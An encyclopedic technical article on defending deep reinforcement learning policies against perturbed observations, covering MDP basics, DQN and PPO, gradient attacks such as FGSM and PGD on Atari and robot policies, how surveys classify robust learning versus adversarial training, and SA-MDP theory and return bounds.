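# Robust Learning and Adversarial Training as Defences for Reinforcement Learning Policies

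## Reinforcement learning policies and perturbed inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives numerical rewards that measure its performance. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Like networks that classify images, these networks can produce a badly wrong output when the input changes by too little for a person to notice. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even policies that perform well can fail this way, whether the change comes from sensor noise or a deliberate attacker. Robust learning and adversarial training are two families of training methods for preventing this failure.

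### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

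A single run of the task is an episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training maximises the expected discounted return, but papers usually report a trained policy's undiscounted total reward. The nominal return is this total when nobody perturbs the policy's observations, and the attacked return is the same policy's total under a stated attack.

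Most learning algorithms rely on estimates of future return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action, which is positive when the action is better than the policy's average choice. An agent that knew Q*, the action-value function of the best possible policy, could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

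Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

### How DQN and PPO learn

The deep Q-network (DQN) turns the Bellman equation into a training loss. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gave a network the last four screens of an Atari game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and had it output one Q-value per available action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except on a fraction of steps when it acts at random to explore. It stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory. After every step it draws a random batch from that memory and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ max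 Q(s′, a′). The batch is random because consecutive screens are nearly identical, and learning from them in order can make training unstable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2015 version of DQN, which computes the target from a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed only periodically, so the target does not change with each update.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, run the current policy for a batch of steps and use a learned value function to estimate the advantage of each action taken. They then raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of actions with negative advantage. The difficulty is that a large update can wreck the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability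 and its old one, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where A is the advantage. Once an action with positive advantage has become 20% more likely than before, the objective offers no gain for pushing it further. After several passes over the batch the agent collects a fresh one. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping at this range scored 0.82 on average. The same method without any limit on the update scored −0.39.

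### What the adversary may change

A DQN agent playing Atari sees only the screen, which is an observation of the game's internal state. The gap between the two is mostly a nuisance in ordinary training, but an attacker can exploit it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that locates itself by GPS. If the reading is slightly off, the car may plan a route that would be safe from where it believes it is, and drive into a wall. In the paper's model, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the adversary changes only the observation. The true state and the reward function stay the same, and the next state depends on the true state and the agent's action.

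An adversary that could show the agent anything at all would make the problem trivial, so the model needs a limit. The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the adversary may show in place of the true state s. In most of the literature it is a box around s:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i }

The number ε is the attack budget. It caps the change to each input separately, so the adversary may alter all of the inputs at once, and it applies afresh at every step. (The DQN and PPO papers also use the letter ε, for the rate of random exploration and for the clipping range. Neither has anything to do with attacks.)

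Perturbation budgets are hard to compare between tasks. Atari experiments usually scale pixels from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit grey scale, which nobody would notice. For robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the inputs are normalised physical quantities such as positions and velocities. Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 1.5 for the arm-like Reacher. Whether 0.075 is small for Hopper depends on how accurate its sensors are.

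### Finding a harmful perturbation

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define the attacker's general problem as finding the input within distance ε of the true one that changes the network's output the most. Trying every input is impractical, but an attacker who has the network's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a chosen loss changes as each part of the input changes.

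The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses that gradient once. It moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

For a classifier, J measures how far the output is from the correct label. A policy has no correct labels, so attackers commonly treat its current highest-ranked action as correct and perturb the input to move the output away from that action.

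A small linear policy shows why small changes to the inputs can be so effective. Suppose the policy has 100 inputs and two actions, left and right. It computes a margin, the score for left minus the score for right, as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and goes left whenever the margin is positive. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and in the current state the margin is 0.4, so the policy goes left. The adversary has a budget of 0.05 per input. It lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change reduces the margin by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but together the 100 changes reduce it by 0.5. The margin falls to −0.1 and the policy goes right, as it would with any budget above 0.04.

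Random noise of the same size has little effect here. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the margin is 0.005 × √100 = 0.05, an eighth of what it would take to flip the action. The shift from deliberately chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from random changes grows only with its square root. A DQN takes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, so for a linear function with equal-sized weights, the chosen changes would shift the output 168 times as much as random ones. Because of this difference, training on images with random noise did little to protect a digit classifier tested by Goodfellow and colleagues. It still misclassified between 86% and 90% of FGSM images, about the same as a network trained without noise.

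In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step in its direction is the best possible. Real policies are nonlinear networks whose gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction that looked worst at the start may not stay worst. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes repeated steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point in the perturbation set and take a small FGSM-like step. If the step leads outside the set, they project the point back to the nearest allowed one. They then recompute the gradient and repeat. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses were tightly clustered, which is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst perturbation that gradients can find, at least for one decision of an image classifier.

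### Attacks on trained policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to show that such perturbations defeat trained Atari policies. (A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir had published a report on disrupting a DQN while it was still learning.) Huang et al. attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders that had been trained with DQN, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO that puts a hard limit on each update) and A3C (which trains a policy and a value function with many parallel learners). They applied FGSM at every step and averaged the return over ten episodes.

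In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one 8-bit grey level, so saving the perturbed screen as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the change. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers after digitisation, which is a rather strong assumption about access. Larger budgets do not require this assumption. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of FGSM that changes a few pixels by a lot instead of all pixels by a little, and this did the most damage for a given ε. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the paddle missed.

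DQN policies were the most vulnerable of the three kinds, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is based on few policies, since Huang and colleagues kept at most three for each game and algorithm and sometimes had only one that played well enough. Their finding that an attacker without access to the target's weights could still lower its return significantly in most games probably matters more. Such an attacker trains another policy for the same game, computes perturbations against it, and adds them to the target's inputs. This attack is weaker than one that uses the target's weights, and weaker still if the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

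Later experiments with stronger attacks found larger drops. Using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues took a standard DQN on Pong from 21, the highest possible score, to −21, the lowest. On Freeway the same attack reduced the score from 34 to 0. They also compared chosen and random perturbations on PPO policies for simulated robots:

| Task | Budget | Nominal return | Random noise | Strongest of five attacks |
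|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |

Walker2d has only 17 inputs, so under a linear approximation a chosen perturbation should shift the policy's output about four times as far as a random one. Yet noise reduced this policy's return by 3%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 80%. The number of inputs does not seem to fully explain this difference.

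### Why errors compound over an episode

An agent's mistake changes the state it faces next, often for the worse, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next image. For example, a walking robot that has begun to tip over is in a position that was rare in its training. The policy is then more likely to err again, even if the adversary does nothing further. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding of errors along the trajectory as the basic difference from supervised learning.

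Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert, has formalised how errors compound. Suppose an agent errs with probability p at each of H steps and can earn a reward of at most 1 per step. If each error lost only the reward for its own step, the expected loss would be at most pH. But an agent that cannot recover may lose the reward for every remaining step too, and the loss can grow as pH², up to a ceiling of H. For p = 0.001 and H = 100, pH is 0.1 and pH² is 10. Ross and Bagnell proved the upper bound in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. These results concern errors that no adversary has caused, so they apply to attacks only by analogy. An adversary can make errors far more frequent and choose when they happen.

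The timing of an attack matters a good deal because many errors are harmless. In Pong, it makes no difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) exploited this by attacking only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst, which they took as a sign that the moment was critical. Across five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step, while attacking only a quarter as often. They also built an attack that steers the agent to a state the attacker chooses. It predicts future screens, plans a sequence of actions leading to that state, and perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the plan. The agent reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time.

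A defence has to protect the return over a whole episode, and the number of individual actions an attack can change is only a rough guide to how well it does so. Robust learning, which some authors call regularisation, changes the training objective so that the policy's outputs or values remain reliable for every observation in the perturbation set, without collecting attacked episodes. Adversarial training instead changes the training data. An adversary perturbs the agent's observations during training, and the agent learns from the resulting experience.

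## Which methods count as robust learning and which as adversarial training

Researchers have not settled on names for these two families. Surveys published since 2020 use "robust learning" for different sets of methods and can place the same algorithm under different headings.

### How surveys group the defences

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama et al., 2020) sorts most defences into five groups. Adversarial training means retraining a policy on adversarial examples along with ordinary ones. Kos and Song (2017) retrained an A3C policy for Pong this way, using random noise and FGSM, and the retrained policy also withstood FGSM at perturbation sizes it had not trained on. Game-theoretic methods treat training as a contest between the agent and an opponent. Adversarial detection is meant to identify perturbed inputs and discard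 them, and defensive distillation trains one network to imitate another's output probabilities. The paper defines robust learning as training that protects against attacks made during training.

That definition does not fit the methods they list under it. Two of them, SA-Reg and RADIAL, are meant to protect a finished policy at test time. SA-Reg, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with the SA-MDP, penalises changes in a policy's output, and RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, minimises an upper bound on the training loss under perturbation. They also list ATLA, although it trains the agent against an adversary that is itself learning. RARL, in which Pinto and colleagues had a second agent push a simulated robot off balance, counts as game-theoretic, yet two methods derived directly from it count as robust learning. CARRL leaves training unchanged and instead computes a lower bound on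 each action's Q-value while the policy is running, then uses these bounds to choose the action.

Later authors used the same terms but grouped the methods differently. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide defences into only three groups (adversarial training, robust learning and detection) and put RARL under adversarial training. Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, follow the scheme of Ilahi and colleagues but use "robust learning" for penalties like SA-Reg, which they extend to multi-agent tasks.

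*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a category called competitive training, for methods in which the agent and the source of the perturbations evolve together, and places RARL in it. The paper defines robust learning as training that explicitly accounts for uncertainty in the environment and for potential adversaries. This definition is broad enough to cover its other two training categories.

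*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) groups methods largely by how they handle the worst case. An adversary finds harmful perturbations, so the true worst loss is at least as high as the loss it finds. A relaxation computes an upper bound on the worst loss. The distinction is useful but doesn't separate methods cleanly, because the SA-MDP work appears under both relaxation and regularisation.

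Five methods show how much the surveys differ: RARL; RADIAL; ARPL, by Mandlekar and colleagues, which computes perturbations from gradients while the agent trains; action-robust MDPs, in which an adversary interferes with the agent's actions; and a method for correcting noisy rewards.

| Method | Ilahi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Game-theoretic | Competitive training | Training with adversaries |
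| ARPL | Robust learning | Robust learning | Training with adversaries |
| Action-robust MDPs | Robust learning | Robust learning | Training with adversaries |
| RADIAL | Robust learning | Robust learning | Relaxation |
| Reward correction | Robust learning | Robust learning | Model estimation |

Two papers from September 2026 use a simpler division. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) write that one can make an algorithm robust by changing either how it collects samples or its learning objective. In their unified account of regularisation, they call the two families attack-driven and regularization-based. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also separates adversarial training from regularisation.

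### The test: loss or experience

The division comes down to one question: does the method alter the loss, or the experience that the agent learns from?

In robust learning, training usually minimises

L_RL + λ L_robust

where L_RL is the ordinary loss of PPO or DQN, L_robust is a term that grows when the policy behaves badly somewhere in the perturbation set, and the weight λ sets the balance between them.

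Adversarial training can keep the ordinary loss, because the agent acts on perturbed observations and learns from the rewards and states that follow.

In practice, a method counts as adversarial training if the agent acts on perturbed observations or stores them in its replay memory. It counts as robust learning if perturbed observations are used only to calculate the loss.

This distinction barely matters for an image classifier. Mądry and colleagues replace each training image with its worst perturbed version and compute the usual loss. The computation is the same whether one calls this new data or a new loss (the largest loss in the perturbation set). The two differ in reinforcement learning, where each action affects the next state. A walking robot that trains under attack will stumble and practise recovering. A robot trained with a robust loss on ordinary episodes learns to act consistently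 near the states it already visits, but it may rarely encounter states in which it is half fallen.

Schott and colleagues object that WocaR-RL, a robust learning method, trains on unperturbed episodes, so the agent doesn't explore some states it might reach under attack, and its policy may remain vulnerable there. Andam and colleagues nevertheless consider regularisation generally preferable because it needs no additional trajectories. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how far an attack can push the agent from its usual states and how much computation the simulator needs.

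### Hard cases

SA-Reg looks like adversarial training at first sight, because its loss contains an attack problem:

max D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ), over all ŝ in B(s)

Here D measures the difference between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at the perturbed observation. Finding the ŝ that maximises D is the problem an attacker usually solves, and Zhou and Liu use PGD to solve a similar one in their own loss. SA-Reg is still robust learning because it uses this ŝ only to compute the penalty, and the agent does not act on it.

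WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate each action's return under the worst perturbations. That network learns from ordinary episodes and its estimates enter the policy's loss, which makes the method robust learning. Liang and colleagues nevertheless titled their 2022 paper *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, and Schott and colleagues classify it as regularised adversarial training.

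A more recent method, virtual alternating training (VALT), removes the need to train the adversary separately. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a fixed policy, the adversary's optimal value function is therefore the negative of the agent's value function under that adversary. This means the agent's own value estimates are enough to work out what the adversary would do. VALT has the same goal as ATLA, but it counts as robust learning because the adversary enters through the value update and requires no additional interaction with the environment.

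Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, is the closest to the boundary between robust learning and adversarial training. It reweights ordinary episodes to estimate the return under attack. For each action the agent took, it divides the action's probability under a worst-case perturbation by its probability under the policy that collected the data, then multiplies these ratios along the episode. If an attack would have halved the probability of three good actions in a row, the reward that followed them counts for an eighth as much. Nobody attacks the agent while it collects the data, so the change is to the loss. Multiplying the ratios lets Advis account for effects over many steps, but reweighting cannot supply states that the ordinary episodes never reached. The weights can also collapse towards zero or explode. To limit this, Andam and colleagues raise the attack budget gradually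 and compute the estimates over short windows of an episode.

ARPL is adversarial training, even if surveys label it differently, because the agent learns from episodes in which FGSM perturbs its observations and physical parameters such as friction and mass. ATLA is also adversarial training. So is RARL, which trains the agent against a trained opponent, an idea that later methods borrowed. However, RARL's opponent applies forces to the robot and does not change its observations, and the method was not designed to handle falsified observations.

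Some algorithms combine robust learning with adversarial training. Schott and colleagues describe time-discounted robust training, in which an adversary trains jointly with the agent while a penalty on the policy, strongest early in the episode, keeps learning stable. Researchers have also added SA-Reg to attack-driven methods, and Andam and colleagues report that this consistently improves robustness. It makes more sense to classify the parts of such combinations separately than to give the whole algorithm one label.

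### Robust learning in its wide sense

Much of what the surveys call robust learning has little to do with perturbed observations. Wu and colleagues' summary table lists eight works under that heading. Two concern corrupted rewards, one concerns perturbed actions, one concerns changes in the environment, and one is a method for image classifiers. The other three concern perturbed observations: ARPL, RADIAL and a defence based on parameter noise.

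NoisyNets explore by adding noise to the network's weights, known as parameter noise, instead of taking random actions. Behzadan and Munir proposed this as a defence in 2018, arguing that a noisy network generalises better and that perturbations computed on another network transfer to it less well. They tested it against FGSM attacks on Enduro, Assault and Breakout. According to Ilahi and colleagues, ordinary agents' scores fell significantly, while agents retrained with parameter noise still performed very well.

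The evidence for parameter noise is mixed. In another comparison by the same two authors, agents that explored with random actions were more robust to attacks during training than agents with parameter noise, although the noisy agents recovered faster. Parameter noise is neither robust learning nor adversarial training because, although it changes the agent's experience, no adversary chooses it and it does not enforce anything over a perturbation set.

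**Corrected rewards.** Wang and colleagues study agents that sometimes receive the wrong reward because of a faulty sensor or an attacker. They use a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of observing each reward for each true one, to compute substitute rewards that average out to the true reward. For example, if the true reward is 0 or 1 and each is misreported as the other 10% of the time, the agent treats an observed 1 as 1.125 and an observed 0 as −0.125. When the true reward is 1, the average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and when the true reward is 0, it is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

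For PPO, Ilahi and colleagues report average improvements of 67.5% at a 10% error rate and 46.7% at a 30% error rate. Kumar and colleagues instead trained a network to filter out false rewards, but the agent began to learn from the false rewards once more than half of all rewards were perturbed. Neither method helps a policy that is already deployed because, as Schott and colleagues point out, the reward function is used only during training.

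Distributional robustness methods protect against an environment, or a policy, that differs from what the agent assumed. Xu and colleagues distinguish two formulations for the environment. A robust MDP has a set of possible transition and reward functions, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them. A distributionally robust MDP has a set of probability distributions over those functions, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution. On an unfamiliar floor, a robot using the first formulation would plan for the most slippery surface possible. With the second, it would plan for the worst plausible mix of surfaces, which is usually less conservative.

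Smirnova and colleagues applied the idea to the policy in 2019. An ordinary Bellman update evaluates a state by averaging Q(s, a) over the policy's action probabilities. Their distributionally robust operator uses the lowest average that any nearby policy would give:

min Σ π̃(a|s) Q(s, a), over all π̃ with KL(π̃ ‖ π) ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and δ limits that distance. This gives a cautious lower estimate of the state's value, which discourages risky exploration while the agent has little data. The method changes the value update, but its set contains nearby policies and has no explicit link to what the policy would do on a nearby observation.

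Tessler and colleagues' **action-robust MDPs** protect against faults between the decision and its execution, such as a weak motor or an unexpected push. In the probabilistic version (PR-MDP), an adversary's action occasionally replaces the agent's. In the noisy version (NR-MDP), the adversary perturbs every action, so the robot executes a blend of the agent's action and the adversary's. Xu and colleagues explain that this perturbation is adversarial, although Wu and colleagues describe it as Gaussian noise. In the deep-learning implementation, an adversary trains alongside the agent, and its actions affect what happens in the episode. Action-robust MDPs therefore count as adversarial training, although the adversary doesn't change the observations. Ilahi and colleagues also report better performance when actions aren't perturbed.

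### Representative works and their costs

Most of the extra work in adversarial training is training the adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues say that ATLA and its successor PA-ATLA, which uses the PA-AD adversary, need twice the number of training samples. Adversaries that only follow a gradient don't need this training.

Andam and colleagues compare methods on whether they need additional samples, whether they need additional networks, and whether they account for effects over many steps. SA-Reg and RADIAL need neither samples nor networks, but they consider only one state at a time. WocaR-RL accounts for effects over many steps but needs an extra network. Only Advis does so without additional samples or networks, which is perhaps to be expected, since its designers chose the criteria. The comparison leaves out computing time, although RADIAL, WocaR-RL, Advis and commonly SA-Reg use convex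 relaxation to bound the network's outputs, which adds computation to the updates.

| Family | Work | Year | What it alters | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Kos and Song | 2017 | Observations | Gradients for the perturbations |
| Adversarial training | ARPL | 2017 | Observations and physical parameters | Gradients for the perturbations |
| Adversarial training | RARL | 2017 | Forces on the robot | A second agent |
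| Adversarial training | Action-robust MDPs | 2019 | Executed actions | An adversary network |
| Adversarial training | ATLA | 2021 | Observations | A second agent, about twice the samples |
| Adversarial training | PA-ATLA | 2022 | Observations | A second agent, about twice the samples |
| Robust learning | SA-Reg | 2020 | Loss: penalty on output changes | A worst-case search or output bounds |
| Robust learning | RADIAL | 2021 | Loss: upper bound under perturbation | Output bounds |
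| Robust learning | WocaR-RL | 2022 | Loss: worst-case action values | Output bounds and one network |
| Robust learning | VALT | 2025 | Value update: adversary computed inside it | Computing the adversary |
| Robust learning | Advis | 2026 | Loss: reweighted returns | Output bounds |
| Neither | NoisyNets defence | 2018 | Exploration | Noise parameters |
| Neither | Distributionally robust policy iteration | 2019 | Value update: worst nearby policy | A worst-case search over policies |
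| Neither | Reward confusion matrix | 2020 | Rewards | Estimating the error rates |

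## What can be proved about an agent that sees perturbed states

Most of the theory of perturbed observations goes back to the 2020 paper in which Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP. They showed that every fixed policy has a worst adversary, which standard methods can find. Finding the best policy against an adversary that will adapt to it is much harder, and a policy that is best from every state may not exist.

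### The SA-MDP and related models

In an SA-MDP, the adversary shows the agent an observation ν(s) from B(s) in place of the true state s, so the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is a fixed, deterministic function of the current state. FGSM meets this assumption because it always produces the same perturbation for a given state and network.

In the robust MDPs that Nilim and El Ghaoui (2004) and Iyengar (2005) developed, the agent sees the true state and only the dynamics are uncertain. If the environment picks the worst next-state distribution P separately for each state and action, the best achievable value satisfies

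V(s) = max over a, min over P, of Σ P(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This model has stronger guarantees than the SA-MDP. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives conditions on the uncertainty set, including convexity, under which an optimal stationary policy exists (one that depends only on the current state). One exception is a model in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), where the agent must also track how many times the dynamics have deviated from their usual form. The optimal policy is stationary if that count is treated as part of the state.

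An agent in a robust MDP can choose the best action for each state separately. In an SA-MDP, the agent sees only the perturbed state ŝ, so it must respond in the same way whichever state the adversary has disguised as ŝ. A choice that helps in one of these states may hurt in another.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also hides the true state, but its observations follow fixed probabilities. It can model a GPS receiver with random error, but not an attacker who studies the car's route planner and picks the most damaging error, because the observations then depend on the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that finding the best policy against a fixed adversary ν is exactly a POMDP. This makes the agent's task harder than in RARL, where an agent facing a fixed opponent only has to solve an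 ordinary MDP.

| Model | What the agent sees | What is uncertain | Is there an optimal stationary policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | True state | Only chance | Yes |
| Robust MDP | True state | Dynamics, worst case | Yes, for suitable sets |
| POMDP | Noisy observation | True state, with known probabilities | Often not, since memory helps |
| SA-MDP | Observation chosen from B(s) | True state, worst case | Not always |

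### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Suppose first that both the policy and the adversary are fixed. Together they behave like a single ordinary policy, which in state s acts as π would on seeing ν(s). The usual Bellman equation therefore holds with one substitution:

V(s) = Σ π(a|ν(s)) Σ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. To find the worst adversary for the same policy, one lets the adversary choose the observation in each state:

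V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s), of Σ π(a|ŝ) Σ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Zhang and colleagues turn this equation into an algorithm that starts with a value of zero for every state. In each sweep, it tries every allowed observation in each state and keeps the lowest result as that state's new value. It repeats the sweeps until the values stop changing.

The algorithm works because the update is a contraction, meaning that each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to the same answer from any starting values. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 1 takes at most about 460 sweeps.

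The adversary's problem is also an ordinary MDP. In this MDP the states are the true states, and an action is a choice of observation to show. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and its transition probabilities are

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

To rule out observations outside B(s), Zhang and colleagues attach a penalty to them so large that the optimal adversary never uses them.

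A worst-case adversary exists under the same mild conditions as an optimal policy in an MDP. It needs neither randomness nor memory, so restricting ν to a fixed function of the state does not weaken the attacker against a stationary policy, though it might against an agent that remembers past observations. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train an adversary by treating the agent as part of the environment, without access to the agent's weights or gradients. SA-RL uses this approach.

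The guarantees apply only to problems small enough to list every state and every allowed observation. A neural network adversary may be weaker than the worst possible one, so the return measured under its attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A defence may therefore look robust only because the adversary was poorly trained.

### Why there may be no best policy

Zhang and colleagues prove their negative results with a world of three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next one. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 100. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

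Without an adversary, the best policy is to move on from S1 and then stay. Under attack, this policy earns nothing. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves on. The same attack works against every deterministic policy that acts differently in different states. The only deterministic policies that earn anything under attack are always staying and always moving on.

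| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normal optimum, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on 10% of the time, attacked | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

An agent that chooses each action by flipping a coin ignores its observations, so the adversary can't influence its actions. It earns 50 from every state, while every deterministic policy earns less than that from at least one of the three. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one from every state.

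In the same example, no stationary policy achieves the best possible value from all three states at once, so an optimal stationary policy need not exist. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must always stay, whatever it sees, because the adversary can show it anything. But then it earns nothing from S1, where flipping a coin earns 50. The last row of the table shows a milder form of this trade-off. If the agent moves on 5% of the time instead of 10%, its value rises to 70.3 from S2 but falls to 59.3 from S1.

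Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might avoid this problem. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-state example to prove that such policies do not. For example, if an adversary shows S2 at every step, wherever the agent is, the agent's observations are the same from every starting state. In the paper's model, the agent does not see its rewards either, so it cannot work out that it is stuck in S1.

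"Best" here means best from every state at once, which is more than reinforcement learning normally requires. The usual goal is to maximise the average return over a given distribution of starting states. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that once this distribution is fixed, an optimal policy exists among policies with memory, at least when states, actions and observations are finite in number. An engineer who knows the distribution therefore has a well-defined target. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for games with several agents.

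Finding that policy is a separate problem. Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two half-steps, one for the adversary's choice and one for the agent's. This turns an SA-MDP into a kind of game that an existing solver can solve arbitrarily close to the optimum. They ran it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 periods ahead, which is far short of a full episode. Robust learning and adversarial training as practised today have no comparable guarantee.

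### How much return an attack can cost

Even when the best policy cannot be found, Zhang and colleagues can bound how much a given policy loses under attack. The bound depends on how much the policy's action probabilities can change within the perturbation set, measured by total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are the same and 1 when no action is possible under both. For example, if a policy chooses only between left and right, and goes left 60% of the time at the true state and 50% of the time at a perturbed observation, the distance is 0.1.

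To derive the bound, they treat the attacked policy as a second policy and apply a 2017 theorem by Achiam and colleagues on how far the returns of two policies can differ. In every state,

V(s) − V_attacked(s) ≤ α · max D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

where the maximum is over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). The 2020 paper gives the constant as α = 2(1 + γ/(1−γ)²) max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward for a single step. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues found that the derivation had dropped a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one of its two terms. The correct constant is

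α = 2 max|R| / (1−γ)²

With rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the constant by 1% at γ = 0.99, from 19,802 to 20,000, but from 6 to 8 at γ = 0.5.

Both versions of the bound are far too large to guarantee anything in practice. With these rewards, every value lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce a value by more than 200. The bound reaches 200 at a distance of 0.01, and at larger distances it holds for any policy. For a policy that draws a single continuous action from a normal distribution, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to moving the mean by about 2.5% of the standard deviation. For a deterministic policy, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is 20,000 if the adversary can change the policy's action in even one state.

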